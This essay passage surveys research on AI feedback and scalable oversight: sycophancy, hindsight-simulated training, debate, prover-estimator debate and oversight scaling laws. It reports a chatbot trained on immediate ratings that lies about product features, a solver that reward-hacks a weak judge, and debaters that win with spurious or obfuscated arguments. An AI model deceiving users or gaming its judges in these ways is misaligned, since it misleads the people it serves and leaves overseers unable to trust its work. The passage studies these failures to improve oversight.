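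Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models* reports that the study also found Claude to be sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of those where he didn't. This is awkward for anyone who wants carers to answer to the people they care for, because people correct a carer by pushing back. Giving way improves Claude's answer if the user is right, but confirms his mistake if he is wrong. A model trained never to give way would ignore true objections as well as false ones.

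### Corrections that models miss

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how much user feedback helps models correct their answers. They collected 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations, such as users rephrasing a request or pointing out an error. A model then revised each original answer twice, once with the feedback and once without it, and another model judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. Feedback raised the share of complaints resolved from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash, a large model, and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B, a small one.

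These figures are based on the assumption that the users were right. A revision counted as a success if it did what the user had asked for, and a model that has seen the request will naturally do that more often. People who checked a sample of the judgements on real conversations agreed with them only weakly (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

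The researchers therefore ran a cleaner test with deliberately planted faults. In one example, a command for deleting inactive accounts lost its condition and would have deleted every account. In this test, human checkers agreed well with the judgements (kappa 0.81). Feedback raised the share of faults fixed from 86% to 96% for the large model and from 43% to 78% for the small one. In a smaller run, even feedback that said only that the answer was wrong raised the share from 86% to 90% for the large model and from 49% to 60% for the small one. But the model that planted each fault also wrote the feedback, so the feedback was accurate by design. Together, the two tests show that models can make good use of a true correction, but they don't measure how often users' corrections are true.

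AI judges often failed to recognise the improvement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the real cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two revisions was better. The judge saw the user's request but not the complaint. It chose the corrected answer in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one, and otherwise chose the faulty answer or called a tie. Some of these apparent errors may be cases where the wrong answer was counted as fixed. With planted faults, where it is clearer which answer was fixed, the judge still chose the corrected answer in only 55% of cases for the large model, but in 81% for the small one.

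When two answers differed only by one planted fault, the judge preferred the sound one at least 96% of the time. It was less reliable when the answers also differed in other ways. Models that revised without feedback made more changes to style, and the judge seems to have favored them for it.

Judges also had more trouble with faults they could not have fixed themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose correctly 88% of the time on problems it could solve without feedback, but 72% of the time on problems where it had needed feedback. A developer who replaced users with an AI judge would therefore tend to lose the corrections the model most needed.

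### What a user is in a position to know

Users are the best source on what they wanted. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had to discard about half the feedback they found because it didn't apply to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, someone who had asked for a pasta recipe might add that it should be vegan. Discarding such feedback makes sense for a general test of quality, but no model could have known that he wanted a vegan recipe before he said so, and he can hardly be wrong about it. Users can also report that a program crashed on their computer, or that a message they had sent didn't sound like them.

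Users are much less able to judge a claim they cannot check independently, and least able when they have already accepted it. A model may judge better in such cases. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the model grader could recognise a persecution story from the transcript, while the person telling it gave Claude a thumbs-up.

Neither the user nor a second model can reliably judge the answers to some questions. When a man asks whether his wife is manipulating him, Claude has only his account of her. He has lived with her for years, but he may be wrong about why she acts as she does, and a second model reading the transcript would know no more than Claude. His wife could correct all three of them, but she isn't in the conversation and nobody asks her to rate it.

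## Feedback after the consequences are known

A mother who makes her son practise the piano while he complains may think that he will thank her later. She is counting on how he will respond once he knows more. Kittay told Potma that if such thanks never come, perhaps the act was not care. Waiting is appealing when the present response is uninformative, and some of Claude's users rated it lower after they had acted on its advice. Hindsight feedback is a rating that people give after they learn the consequences of the help or see a simulation of them.

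Philosophers have mostly asked whether later thanks can justify what the carer did, and less often what she can learn from those thanks. They treat the first question as one about paternalism, which *Justifying Paternalism* (Carter, 1977) defines as coercive interference with someone mainly for his own welfare. Gerald Dworkin had suggested in 1972 that parents who restrict a child are wagering that he will come to see the restrictions as wise. Carter developed this idea into a general condition. Part of the condition is that the person consented beforehand, consents afterwards, or would consent if asked or given a relevant piece of information. *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer, 1979) quotes this part in reply to Carter.

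That last possibility covers a patient who never learns that an unwanted treatment saved his life, but who would agree to it if told. His disposition to agree may help to justify the doctor, but she can't use it to correct her judgment unless someone asks him.

Van De Veer later objected that the person might be struck by lightning before he could consent, which would make the rightness of the act a matter of luck. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that prior consent is subject to luck too. A surgeon may have excellent but false evidence that her patient agreed to an operation. If we excuse her because her belief was reasonable, we should also excuse someone who reasonably expected consent that never came. The reply seems right about blame, but a carer who wants to improve needs the person's actual response to learn whether her expectation was mistaken, even if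 it was reasonable.

Chwang also distinguishes consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. You may be glad he did it and still demand that he pay for the bag. On Chwang's account, consenting afterwards means not minding, in the sense of giving up that demand. So thanks may be a response to the outcome rather than an endorsement of the decision. A carer who mistakes gratitude for consent may repeat an act that succeeded by luck.

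A more modest view is that the later response should affect only future decisions. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* considers a man who condemns someone for stopping him from crossing an unsafe bridge. Stopping him was still justified if nobody knew he would object, but stopping him again would be wrong.

### When the carer has shaped the judge

All of this assumes that the person who later judges the care is independent of the carer, but the carer has often helped shape that person's values. John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist whose treatment causes a patient to give up a philosophical belief and later approve of the treatment. Fernández Núñez (2025), in *Paternalistic Interventions*, quotes Rawls's warning that paternalism does not permit attacking someone's convictions and character just because he may consent later. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, agrees that the patient's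 approval can't justify the treatment by itself, but thinks Rawls dismisses such approval too quickly. Ordinary education also changes what children value, and a boy who loves music only because his mother made him practise may still have good reasons for loving it.

Howard's most troubling case is a story from the writer A. J. Liebling. An old man from the Fratellini family of clowns explained on French television why good young clowns had become scarce. He said that when he was a child his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted his son's gratitude, and was presumably grateful for his own upbringing.

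The political theorist Jon Elster described one way such gratitude can arise. When someone's options shrink, he may come to prefer what he can still have without noticing the change, and Elster called preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. The young Fratellini could no longer do most of the things other boys might grow up to do, and he may have come to love clowning because so little else was left. Or he may have loved it for its own sake. Howard argues that the father could not have known which was true, since the son would say he was glad in either case.

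Dependents are especially prone to adapting their preferences to what is available, because the carer controls many of their options. Suppose a care home stops taking a resident on outings. He complains in the first week, but after a few months he no longer wants to go. If a relative asks him then, he says truthfully that he is content. The delay has made his answer less informative than his complaint was.

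Sometimes the person would be glad whatever the carer did. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, discusses parents deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant, a device that would let him follow speech. If they decline, he will probably grow up to value the life and friendships that deafness gave him. If they accept, he will probably be glad they did. This is the case where h equals f in the earlier model of approval, so his gladness is no evidence about the choice. Harman believes it is worse to be deaf and Howard does not, but they agree that the parents can't settle the choice by predicting that they or their son will be glad.

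Howard proposes comparing the attitudes the person would have under each option. This comparison gives a good argument against what the clown's father did, because a son with sound legs would hardly wish that his father had broken them, whatever the injured son came to feel. For the deaf baby, the comparison may not favor either option.

Chwang judges manufactured consent by how it was produced. If a scientist brainwashes a man into approving, Chwang thinks the man's opinion from before the brainwashing should count for more. A small child has no earlier opinion, so Chwang asks whether the carer gained the child's approval by engaging the child's reason or by bypassing it. He admits that he has not worked out where to draw the line between the two.

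In other cases the person's values change for reasons that have little to do with the carer. *Paternalism and Evaluative Shift* (Davies 2017) describes a young woman who would gladly trade a comfortable old age for a slightly better youth. Many people who think like this change their minds as they get older. Davies argues that we may withhold some of her earnings until she is older, because the older woman will bear the cost and is the better judge of what she will want. She would probably have changed her mind with or without the savings scheme, so her thanks are better evidence than the clown's, although she too may simply have got used to the scheme.

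### Simulated hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to give AI training a judge whose information does not depend on the adviser. The raters in Lang and colleagues' examples could not see everything the assistant had done. In the problem *RLHS* addresses, the rater sees the whole conversation but has to predict what will come of it, and the AI's own words affect his prediction.

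The paper defines two values that a rating might measure. In simplified form, they are

foresight value = sum over possible states s of b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = sum over possible states s of p(s) × U(s).

A state s might be that a certain television has a very sharp 8K screen. U(s) is how well the user can expect to do if s is true, given what he will decide after the conversation. The two formulas differ only in the probabilities. The first uses b(s), the user's belief after talking to the AI, and the second uses p(s), which comes from a separate simulation that does not use the conversation. An AI can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic, but nothing it tells him will change p(s), so it can raise the hindsight value only by leading him to a better decision.

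Liang and colleagues tested this mainly with a shopping chatbot. A customer chooses between three products. The chatbot can consult a table of each product's price and eight features, but the customer can't see it. The table has no information for some features. The customer has one absolute requirement and usually wants the cheapest product that meets it. He scores 0 if he buys nothing and −1 if his purchase doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise, his score is the price of the cheapest product that meets the requirement, divided by the price he paid.

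In one conversation, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both had it, at $1,860 and $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, but the table did not give its resolution. Buying C would have scored 1, and buying A would have scored 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B also had 8K, and he bought it.

The incentive to lie is clearest when none of the televisions has 8K. If the chatbot tells the customer this, he buys nothing and scores 0. If it tells him that two of them have 8K, he expects a score of up to 1 but will get −1. He therefore has reason to prefer the lie if he rates the conversation before he finds out, and the truth if he rates it afterwards. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a chatbot trained on immediate ratings made this false claim, while one trained with hindsight answered that no option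 had 8K.

The training used a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, instead of people. The model played the customer, simulated what happened after the purchase and chose which of two stores had served him better. The researchers collected 10,000 such choices for training on each kind of task. With partial hindsight, the simulated customer learned only about the product he had bought, and with oracle hindsight he learned everything. The results below are for one small chatbot, Llama-2-7B, trained with a reward model and tested on simulated customers. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

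| How the chatbot was trained | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose almost to the maximum while utility fell. Since no purchase can score below −1, an average utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of the customers bought something that lacked what they had asked for. Partial hindsight made utility positive but greatly reduced satisfaction. Immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility when the chatbot recommended restaurants or advised on online courses, and hindsight again improved utility.

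The benefit carried over to other tasks. After training only on shopping, another small model correctly answered 52% of the questions in one test of invented facts, compared with 41% before training and 38% after training on immediate ratings. Its sycophancy score barely changed, from 0.685 to 0.667.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people try one of two finished chatbots. Each participant received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted returns as regret.

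| Measured in people | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who had only the first row would have seen no real difference between the chatbots. People's first ratings of the chatbot trained with hindsight were also related to how well they had done, but the researchers found no such relation for the other chatbot. An honest adviser seems to have made the first ratings more informative as well.

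These people judged chatbots that had been trained on feedback from a simulated judge. In a separate check of only ten scenarios, the simulated judge preferred the same store as most people in every scenario and made the same purchase decisions 95% of the time. The people also didn't have to use the television. They only read a message about whether it met a requirement the researchers had chosen, and anyone can understand such a message.

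The paper also reports a failure. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only A, and he bought it. He scored 770/950, or about 0.81. Like a patient who gets more treatment than he needs, he couldn't tell that he had paid $180 too much. With oracle hindsight, he would have learned about B, but customers seldom get it outside a simulation.

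As Liang and colleagues argue, mistakes in the simulation give the AI no incentive to deceive, because those mistakes don't depend on what it says. But the AI will still learn to give whatever advice works best in the simulated world. If the simulator wrongly assumes that cheap televisions break within a year, training will favour expensive ones. A simulator built from the same model as the chatbot may also share its errors. The chatbot's own model did nearly as well as the larger one in the shopping test, but most of the facts that mattered were already in a table.

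### Real outcomes

Developers can avoid a simulator's mistakes by waiting to see what happens, or by using past events whose outcomes the model has not seen. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used past events in *Future-as-Label*. They took news published up to a certain date, generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next, and had the language model Qwen3-32B give a probability for each. A second model, given later news but not the forecasts, determined what had happened. The reward was the logarithm of the probability p that Qwen3-32B had given the event if it occurred, and the logarithm of 1 − p if it did not.

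This rule penalizes exaggeration. If an event has a 60% chance of happening, a model that predicts 60% scores −0.67 on average, and one that predicts 90% scores −0.98, because the penalty for being confidently wrong outweighs the gain from being confidently right. The immediate ratings in the shopping test instead rewarded the chatbot for raising expectations.

Turtel and colleagues trained the model on 5,120 questions and tested it on later ones, including 293 that people had written for the forecasting website Metaculus. On those 293, its average squared error, known as the Brier score, fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the model was barely better than that before training. The average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events occurred fell from about 22 percentage points to 10. It also did better than a model from the same family with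 seven times as many parameters, which scored 0.211.

The forecasts in this study did not affect the outcomes. An election goes the same way whatever the model predicted, so the result is a fair test of the prediction. Advice changes what people do, so its outcome is harder to interpret. If a man takes a job because an AI recommended it and is happy two years later, nobody can observe how he would have felt in the job he turned down. Even a good result may owe little to good judgement. Howard imagines a father who bets his child's college fund on slot machines and wins four times as much. Averaging over many cases reduces the effect of luck, but the cases have to be similar, and somebody has to record how they ended.

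The forecasts also were not meant to benefit a particular person. Training on resolved events can teach a model how likely a treatment is to work, but not whether a particular patient would accept its side effects, so the patient would still have to state that preference.

### Where hindsight does not reach

Some consequences never become visible, so users still cannot judge a credence quality however long a developer waits before asking for a rating. A man whose software stores passwords carelessly may suffer a break-in and never trace it to the software. A simulation could include the break-in, but only if its builder knew that the code was unsafe, and then checking the code would be simpler.

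Other consequences appear too late for the rating to reflect them. Liang and colleagues prove that a rating gets closer to the true value of the help as the rater sees further ahead. By their formula, if each month counts γ times as much as the month before, a rater who sees N months ahead misses up to γ^(N+1) of the total weight. With γ = 0.99, a rater with two years of hindsight can still miss about 78%. The missing share may not matter for a television, but it does for a career or for how a child turns out.

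When the harm is irreversible, later feedback can protect only the next person, and it may mislead the carer. If an adviser recommends a dangerous mountain route, the climbers who survive may praise her for the best day of their lives, while those who died cannot rate her advice. Simulation has an advantage here because a simulated climber can still rate the advice after a fatal fall. Outside training, a carer facing an irreversible choice has to act on a prediction. Dworkin counted irreversible consequences among the reasons for overruling someone in advance.

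A person can also know exactly what happened and still misread it. The patients in the Houston knee trial knew how their knees felt two years after surgery, but they had nothing to compare that with. The simulated judge in the shopping test was shown how the customer had fared at two stores, so it could compare them. A simulator could in principle show a patient his knee with and without the operation, but in 2000 that would have required knowing what difference the operation made, which the surgeons themselves did not know.

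Hindsight works least well when the help changes what the person values. Liang and colleagues' definitions treat the user's preferences as fixed, and in their experiments the customer who wanted 8K before the conversation still wanted it afterwards. Suppose a chatbot instead persuades him that resolution hardly matters. He buys a cheaper 4K set, enjoys it, and a year later gives the chatbot full marks. The chatbot may have given him good advice, if he sits too far from the screen to see the difference, or it may have talked him out of something he would have loved. He gives the same rating either way, and the utility rule also scores both cases −1, because it compares his purchase with his original requirement. Following Howard, a developer could also ask a simulation of the customer who was never persuaded. If the simulated customer is just as pleased with his 8K set, the two ratings don't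 show which customer got the better advice.

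## Helping people judge work beyond their ability

A customer who learns that the television a chatbot recommended lacks 8K can rate the chatbot without any expertise. Someone rating a long research report gets no such information about its flaws. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists complex programs and summaries of whole books among the kinds of AI output that people find hard to evaluate. A rater can say whether she would accept such work, but she can't judge whether it is good.

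Scalable oversight tries to put her in that position. In the earlier model, h is the chance that someone approves of help that served him, and f is the chance that he approves of help that did not. A method of oversight works if it widens the gap between h and f without first turning the rater into an expert.

### Splitting the work into parts

A rater who hasn't read a long novel can't judge a summary of it, but she can read four pages and check a summary of those. Other raters do the same for the rest of the book. Someone else then checks each chapter summary against the short summaries of its pages, and the process repeats up to the summary of the whole book. Each person reads only a few pages, and every sentence of the final summary is based on something a person has checked.

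*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes factored cognition as an approach in which a person breaks a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. A related proposal, iterated amplification, automates the person's part. Developers train a model to imitate her on small tasks, let her use copies of it as assistants on larger ones, train a new model to imitate what she does with their help, and repeat.

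Checking work part by part can miss faults that appear only in the whole. Someone checking the summary of chapter two of a detective story may reasonably let it omit a remark that seems unimportant, and then the summary of the ending makes no sense. Similarly, a patient with several specialists can receive prescriptions that are each right for one organ but harmful in combination. Someone also has to decide where to split the task. A person who doesn't understand the task may split it badly, and if the AI splits it, the AI controls what she sees.

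### An AI that looks for faults

Confirming a fault is often easier than finding one. A rater who would never notice that a program deletes the wrong files may see it immediately when somebody points to the line.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how much help people need to supervise them. People can do the easiest tasks themselves, and the AI imitates them. There are other tasks they can't do, such as making a robot do a backflip, but they can recognize success. When people can't recognize a good answer either, developers can train an AI to point out flaws in answers as well as to give them. But the AI may point out a flaw that isn't real, in which case someone has to show that the criticism is wrong.

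Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested what a critic adds during training. A language model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a smaller, weaker model judged whether each final answer was right. When the judge worked alone, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its scores rose while its accuracy fell, a failure called reward hacking. The researchers then had the solver's model also act as a critic, arguing against each solution before the judge voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

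Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The two-point gain is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak with the critic, whereas it declined without it. This stability is more useful than the gain because a developer who has no answer key can't see the peak and wouldn't know when to stop training.

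The critic has an incentive to attack sound solutions as well as bad ones. In early runs its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every case, because the judge was biased towards longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though they concede that this can leave too little room to explain a real fault. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A judge who believes these objections rejects good work as well as bad, so both h and f fall.

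### Two sides and a judge

Irving and colleagues proposed having two AIs debate. Each AI answers the same question, then they take turns making short statements, and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

In the paper's example, the judge wants to know where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change her mind after every statement, and she never hears most of the facts about either place. She only has to be right about the last statement, the one the other side can't answer.

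The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, both debaters do best by telling the truth, because an opponent would expose a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question, but they give an example in which it clearly does. Suppose Alice says there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, which is too many for the judge to count. Alice adds that 41,538 of them are below 500,000, which leaves 36,960 in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these figures is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits the half he names in two, and they repeat the process. After about 20 splits they are arguing over a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge can therefore catch a false total with some addition and one easy test.

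Irving and colleagues generalise this with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge who checks an answer directly can handle problems in the class NP, whose correct answers come with a proof she can verify reasonably quickly. If the debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy. It assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never errs on the last small question.

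Their experiment was much simpler. The judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two AIs competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. The revealed pixels were always genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that debate depends on evidence of this kind, because nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. The man who asks an AI whether his wife is manipulating him can offer only his own account, so two AIs debating the question would have no other evidence.

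### Flaws that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can take advantage of this. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give another example involving primes. Alice claims that an enormous number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take longer than anyone can wait. (A widely used form of encryption relies on this difficulty.) Bob therefore knows that Alice is lying, but not where. If he challenges a range at random, he will probably pick one she told the truth about, and lose. Barnes reported in 2020 that such obfuscated arguments had also arisen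 in experiments, without anyone designing them.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, Alice, now called the prover, still splits her claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice picks one of his probabilities, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that part further. The process repeats until the remaining claim is small enough for a person to judge. Alice gains in a round only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error. Her gain is proportional to the size of the error, and Bob loses the same amount.

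Alice's obfuscation gains her very little if exactly one of her ten ranges contains a factor and Bob gives each of her claims a 90% chance of being true. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a true claim, where Bob is off by only a tenth. If she tries the same trick in the next round, he will probably be off by a hundredth. She also earns something at the start if her claim agrees with Bob's estimate of the whole question, but he has run the fast test and thinks the number is almost certainly not prime.

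The researchers prove that Bob can keep a dishonest prover's winnings low in this way with computing power comparable to hers. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if she can answer every part into which she splits her claim and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ.

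If two thirds of published studies support a drug, the claim that most do has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. A chain of ten steps that must all hold is much more fragile, with a ρ of 10. The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. After three rounds, that is 1/256 for the drug and 1/10,000 for the chain. Bob can therefore defeat a long, fragile argument by doubting each step a little, even if the argument is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as a mistake on the safe side, because the method can't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones. Software can be fragile in the same way, since one wrong character may break a program. The researchers suggest that the prover could supply many overlapping tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend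 on any one of them.

The theorem's limit on Bob's computing grows roughly eightfold with each extra part in a split, so Alice can use only a few parts at a time. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three of the researchers later found and corrected the error. The proof still assumes that the person is right about the small claim at the end.

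### Learning from a weaker teacher

Another approach tries to get more out of the judgements the rater can already make, without giving her any help. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes how researchers study this using a small model in place of the human supervisors and a large one in place of a future system that surpasses them. They train the large model on the small one's labels and see how close it comes to a large model trained on correct answers. Earlier work had shown that the large model often does better than the small one.

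A pupil can learn more than the teacher's marks contain. Suppose a teacher marks a thousand sums and gets a hundred wrong through random slips. A pupil who already half knows arithmetic will notice that the ordinary rules account for 900 of the marks and that no simple rule accounts for the rest, so he learns the rules and ignores the slips. But if the teacher always forgets to carry, a simple rule accounts for all her marks, and he may learn her mistake. Irving and colleagues made the same point in 2018, writing that imitation cannot go beyond its training data except by removing unsystematic errors. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment were more like the teacher who forgets to carry, because they tended to accept whatever was well argued.

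Newer methods try to select which labels to use. Lang, Huang and Li (2025) found in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that some weak labels harmed the strong model. They trained a classifier to recognise questions the strong model could already answer, and used the model's own answers for those. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead estimates, before training begins, how far to trust the weak supervision. RAVEN, a method from the 2025 paper on distribution shifts, uses several weak teachers and starts with the examples they all agree on.

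Relying on the strong model's own answers makes sense for facts that it gets right more often than its supervisors do. It makes less sense for what a particular patient wants, because a model can be very confident about that without any input from him.

### Tests with judges who know less

To test any of these methods, researchers need a judge who doesn't know the answer and someone else who does. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, in which non-experts use a model to try to match the performance of experts. Researchers use the experts' answers only to score the result. Some researchers create the difference in knowledge by letting the debaters read a story that the judge cannot see.

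Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), they assign that answer at random, so the AI sometimes argues for a false one. The paper also warns that work on scalable oversight has seldom examined people's tendency to favour what they already believe.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise mixed results from research on debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In early experiments, short debates about a story did not make judges more accurate. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When nothing was hidden, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

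Their own experiment relied on the debaters' greater knowledge, without hiding any information. They recruited 507 people and chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Each participant chose between a true and a false statement on one topic. Most then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three turns of up to 100 words. After reading the debate, they chose again.

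About half the participants held a mistaken general belief about their topic. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to accept that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. The debaters did not know what the participants believed. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| What participants did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
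| Heard one AI argue for one statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then voted by majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted with weight for confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from reading a debate and from both kinds of vote were statistically significant. The researchers calculated the votes by combining judgements they had already collected from individuals, rather than running separate experiments. When groups discussed the debate instead of voting, discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after.

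The comparison with a single AI is weaker evidence than it looks. People who read a debate began ten points behind those who heard one AI, so they had more room to improve. They finished nine points ahead, but the percentages suggest groups of only about 90 and 80 people, so that lead could easily be chance.

People who had read a debate endorsed the true statement 57.6% of the time and the false one 42.4% of the time, which in the earlier model is a gap between h and f of about 0.15. Weighted voting doubles the gap to about 0.31. Either gap is better than none, but a developer who trained on these verdicts would often reward the wrong answer.

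She could get more accurate judgements by keeping only those from people who felt sure. Among individuals who had read a debate, including those in the discussion groups, 61.3% chose correctly. Of the judgements made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74% were correct. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy to 75% but left only 27.6% of the judgements, and those discarded presumably include judgements on the hardest questions.

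The task was also easier than what raters would face in training, because participants knew that one of the two statements was true. Two answers to a real request may both be wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to training by having the judge score an answer proposed by a model, alongside a critic's argument.

People couldn't read enough debates to train a large model, so developers would probably hand most of the judging to weaker AI systems. Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges, and found that reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this could be chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models already knew much more about the topics than the human participants did, so most of them had less to learn from a debate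 and were more likely to be confused by it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that AI judges have also overlooked corrected answers when comparing revisions.

### As the gap in ability grows

The method also has to keep working as AI systems improve. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points below her opponent should win about one game in eleven. The researchers had models of different strengths play four games, including debate, that each pitted an overseer against a system trying to get past it. They estimated how skill in each game rises with a model's general rating.

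From these estimates they calculated how often oversight would succeed if the final system were 400 points above the first overseer. They allowed for intermediate steps, in which a weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. The calculated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games, and all the rates fell further as the overseen system got stronger.

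Debate did comparatively well because, on a set of questions designed to catch out people with common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. But on another set of questions, a model's general ability made little difference to how well it judged or misled. All the judges were AI models, and Engels and colleagues assumed that the two debaters would not work together to deceive the judge.

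The general ratings came from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the reply they prefer. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings may partly reflect what people like rather than how capable a model is, so even their measure of the gap depends on approval.

### Answers without a key

The gap in ability hardly matters in mathematics when a proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The checking program is simple compared with the proofs it checks, and flattery and persistence don't affect its result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions a Lean proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the primes are distributed. Readers don't have to trust Claude or follow its reasoning, but they do have to check that the Lean statement of the theorem matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann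 hypothesis, which is a far smaller job than checking the proof.

Few requests include a statement like that, which a computer can check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which have no proof to check and whose benefit may depend on future systems. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

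The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimate for other human researchers was 77%. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, scored close to chance.

The researchers' preferences are an unreliable standard too. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before discussion, and it reached 77% partly because Baig and colleagues had removed the close calls. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model had done little reasoning and could not search the web. The test also doesn't include how the projects would turn out. When a model's choice differs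 from the researchers', the difference may reflect the model's poor judgement or something the researchers missed.

Models do much better at research when they can measure their progress. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight fixed research problems and measured how much computing they needed to reach a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). After each experiment, it could see whether it was getting closer. By contrast, someone choosing between two proposals has to decide which problem is worth solving before seeing any results.

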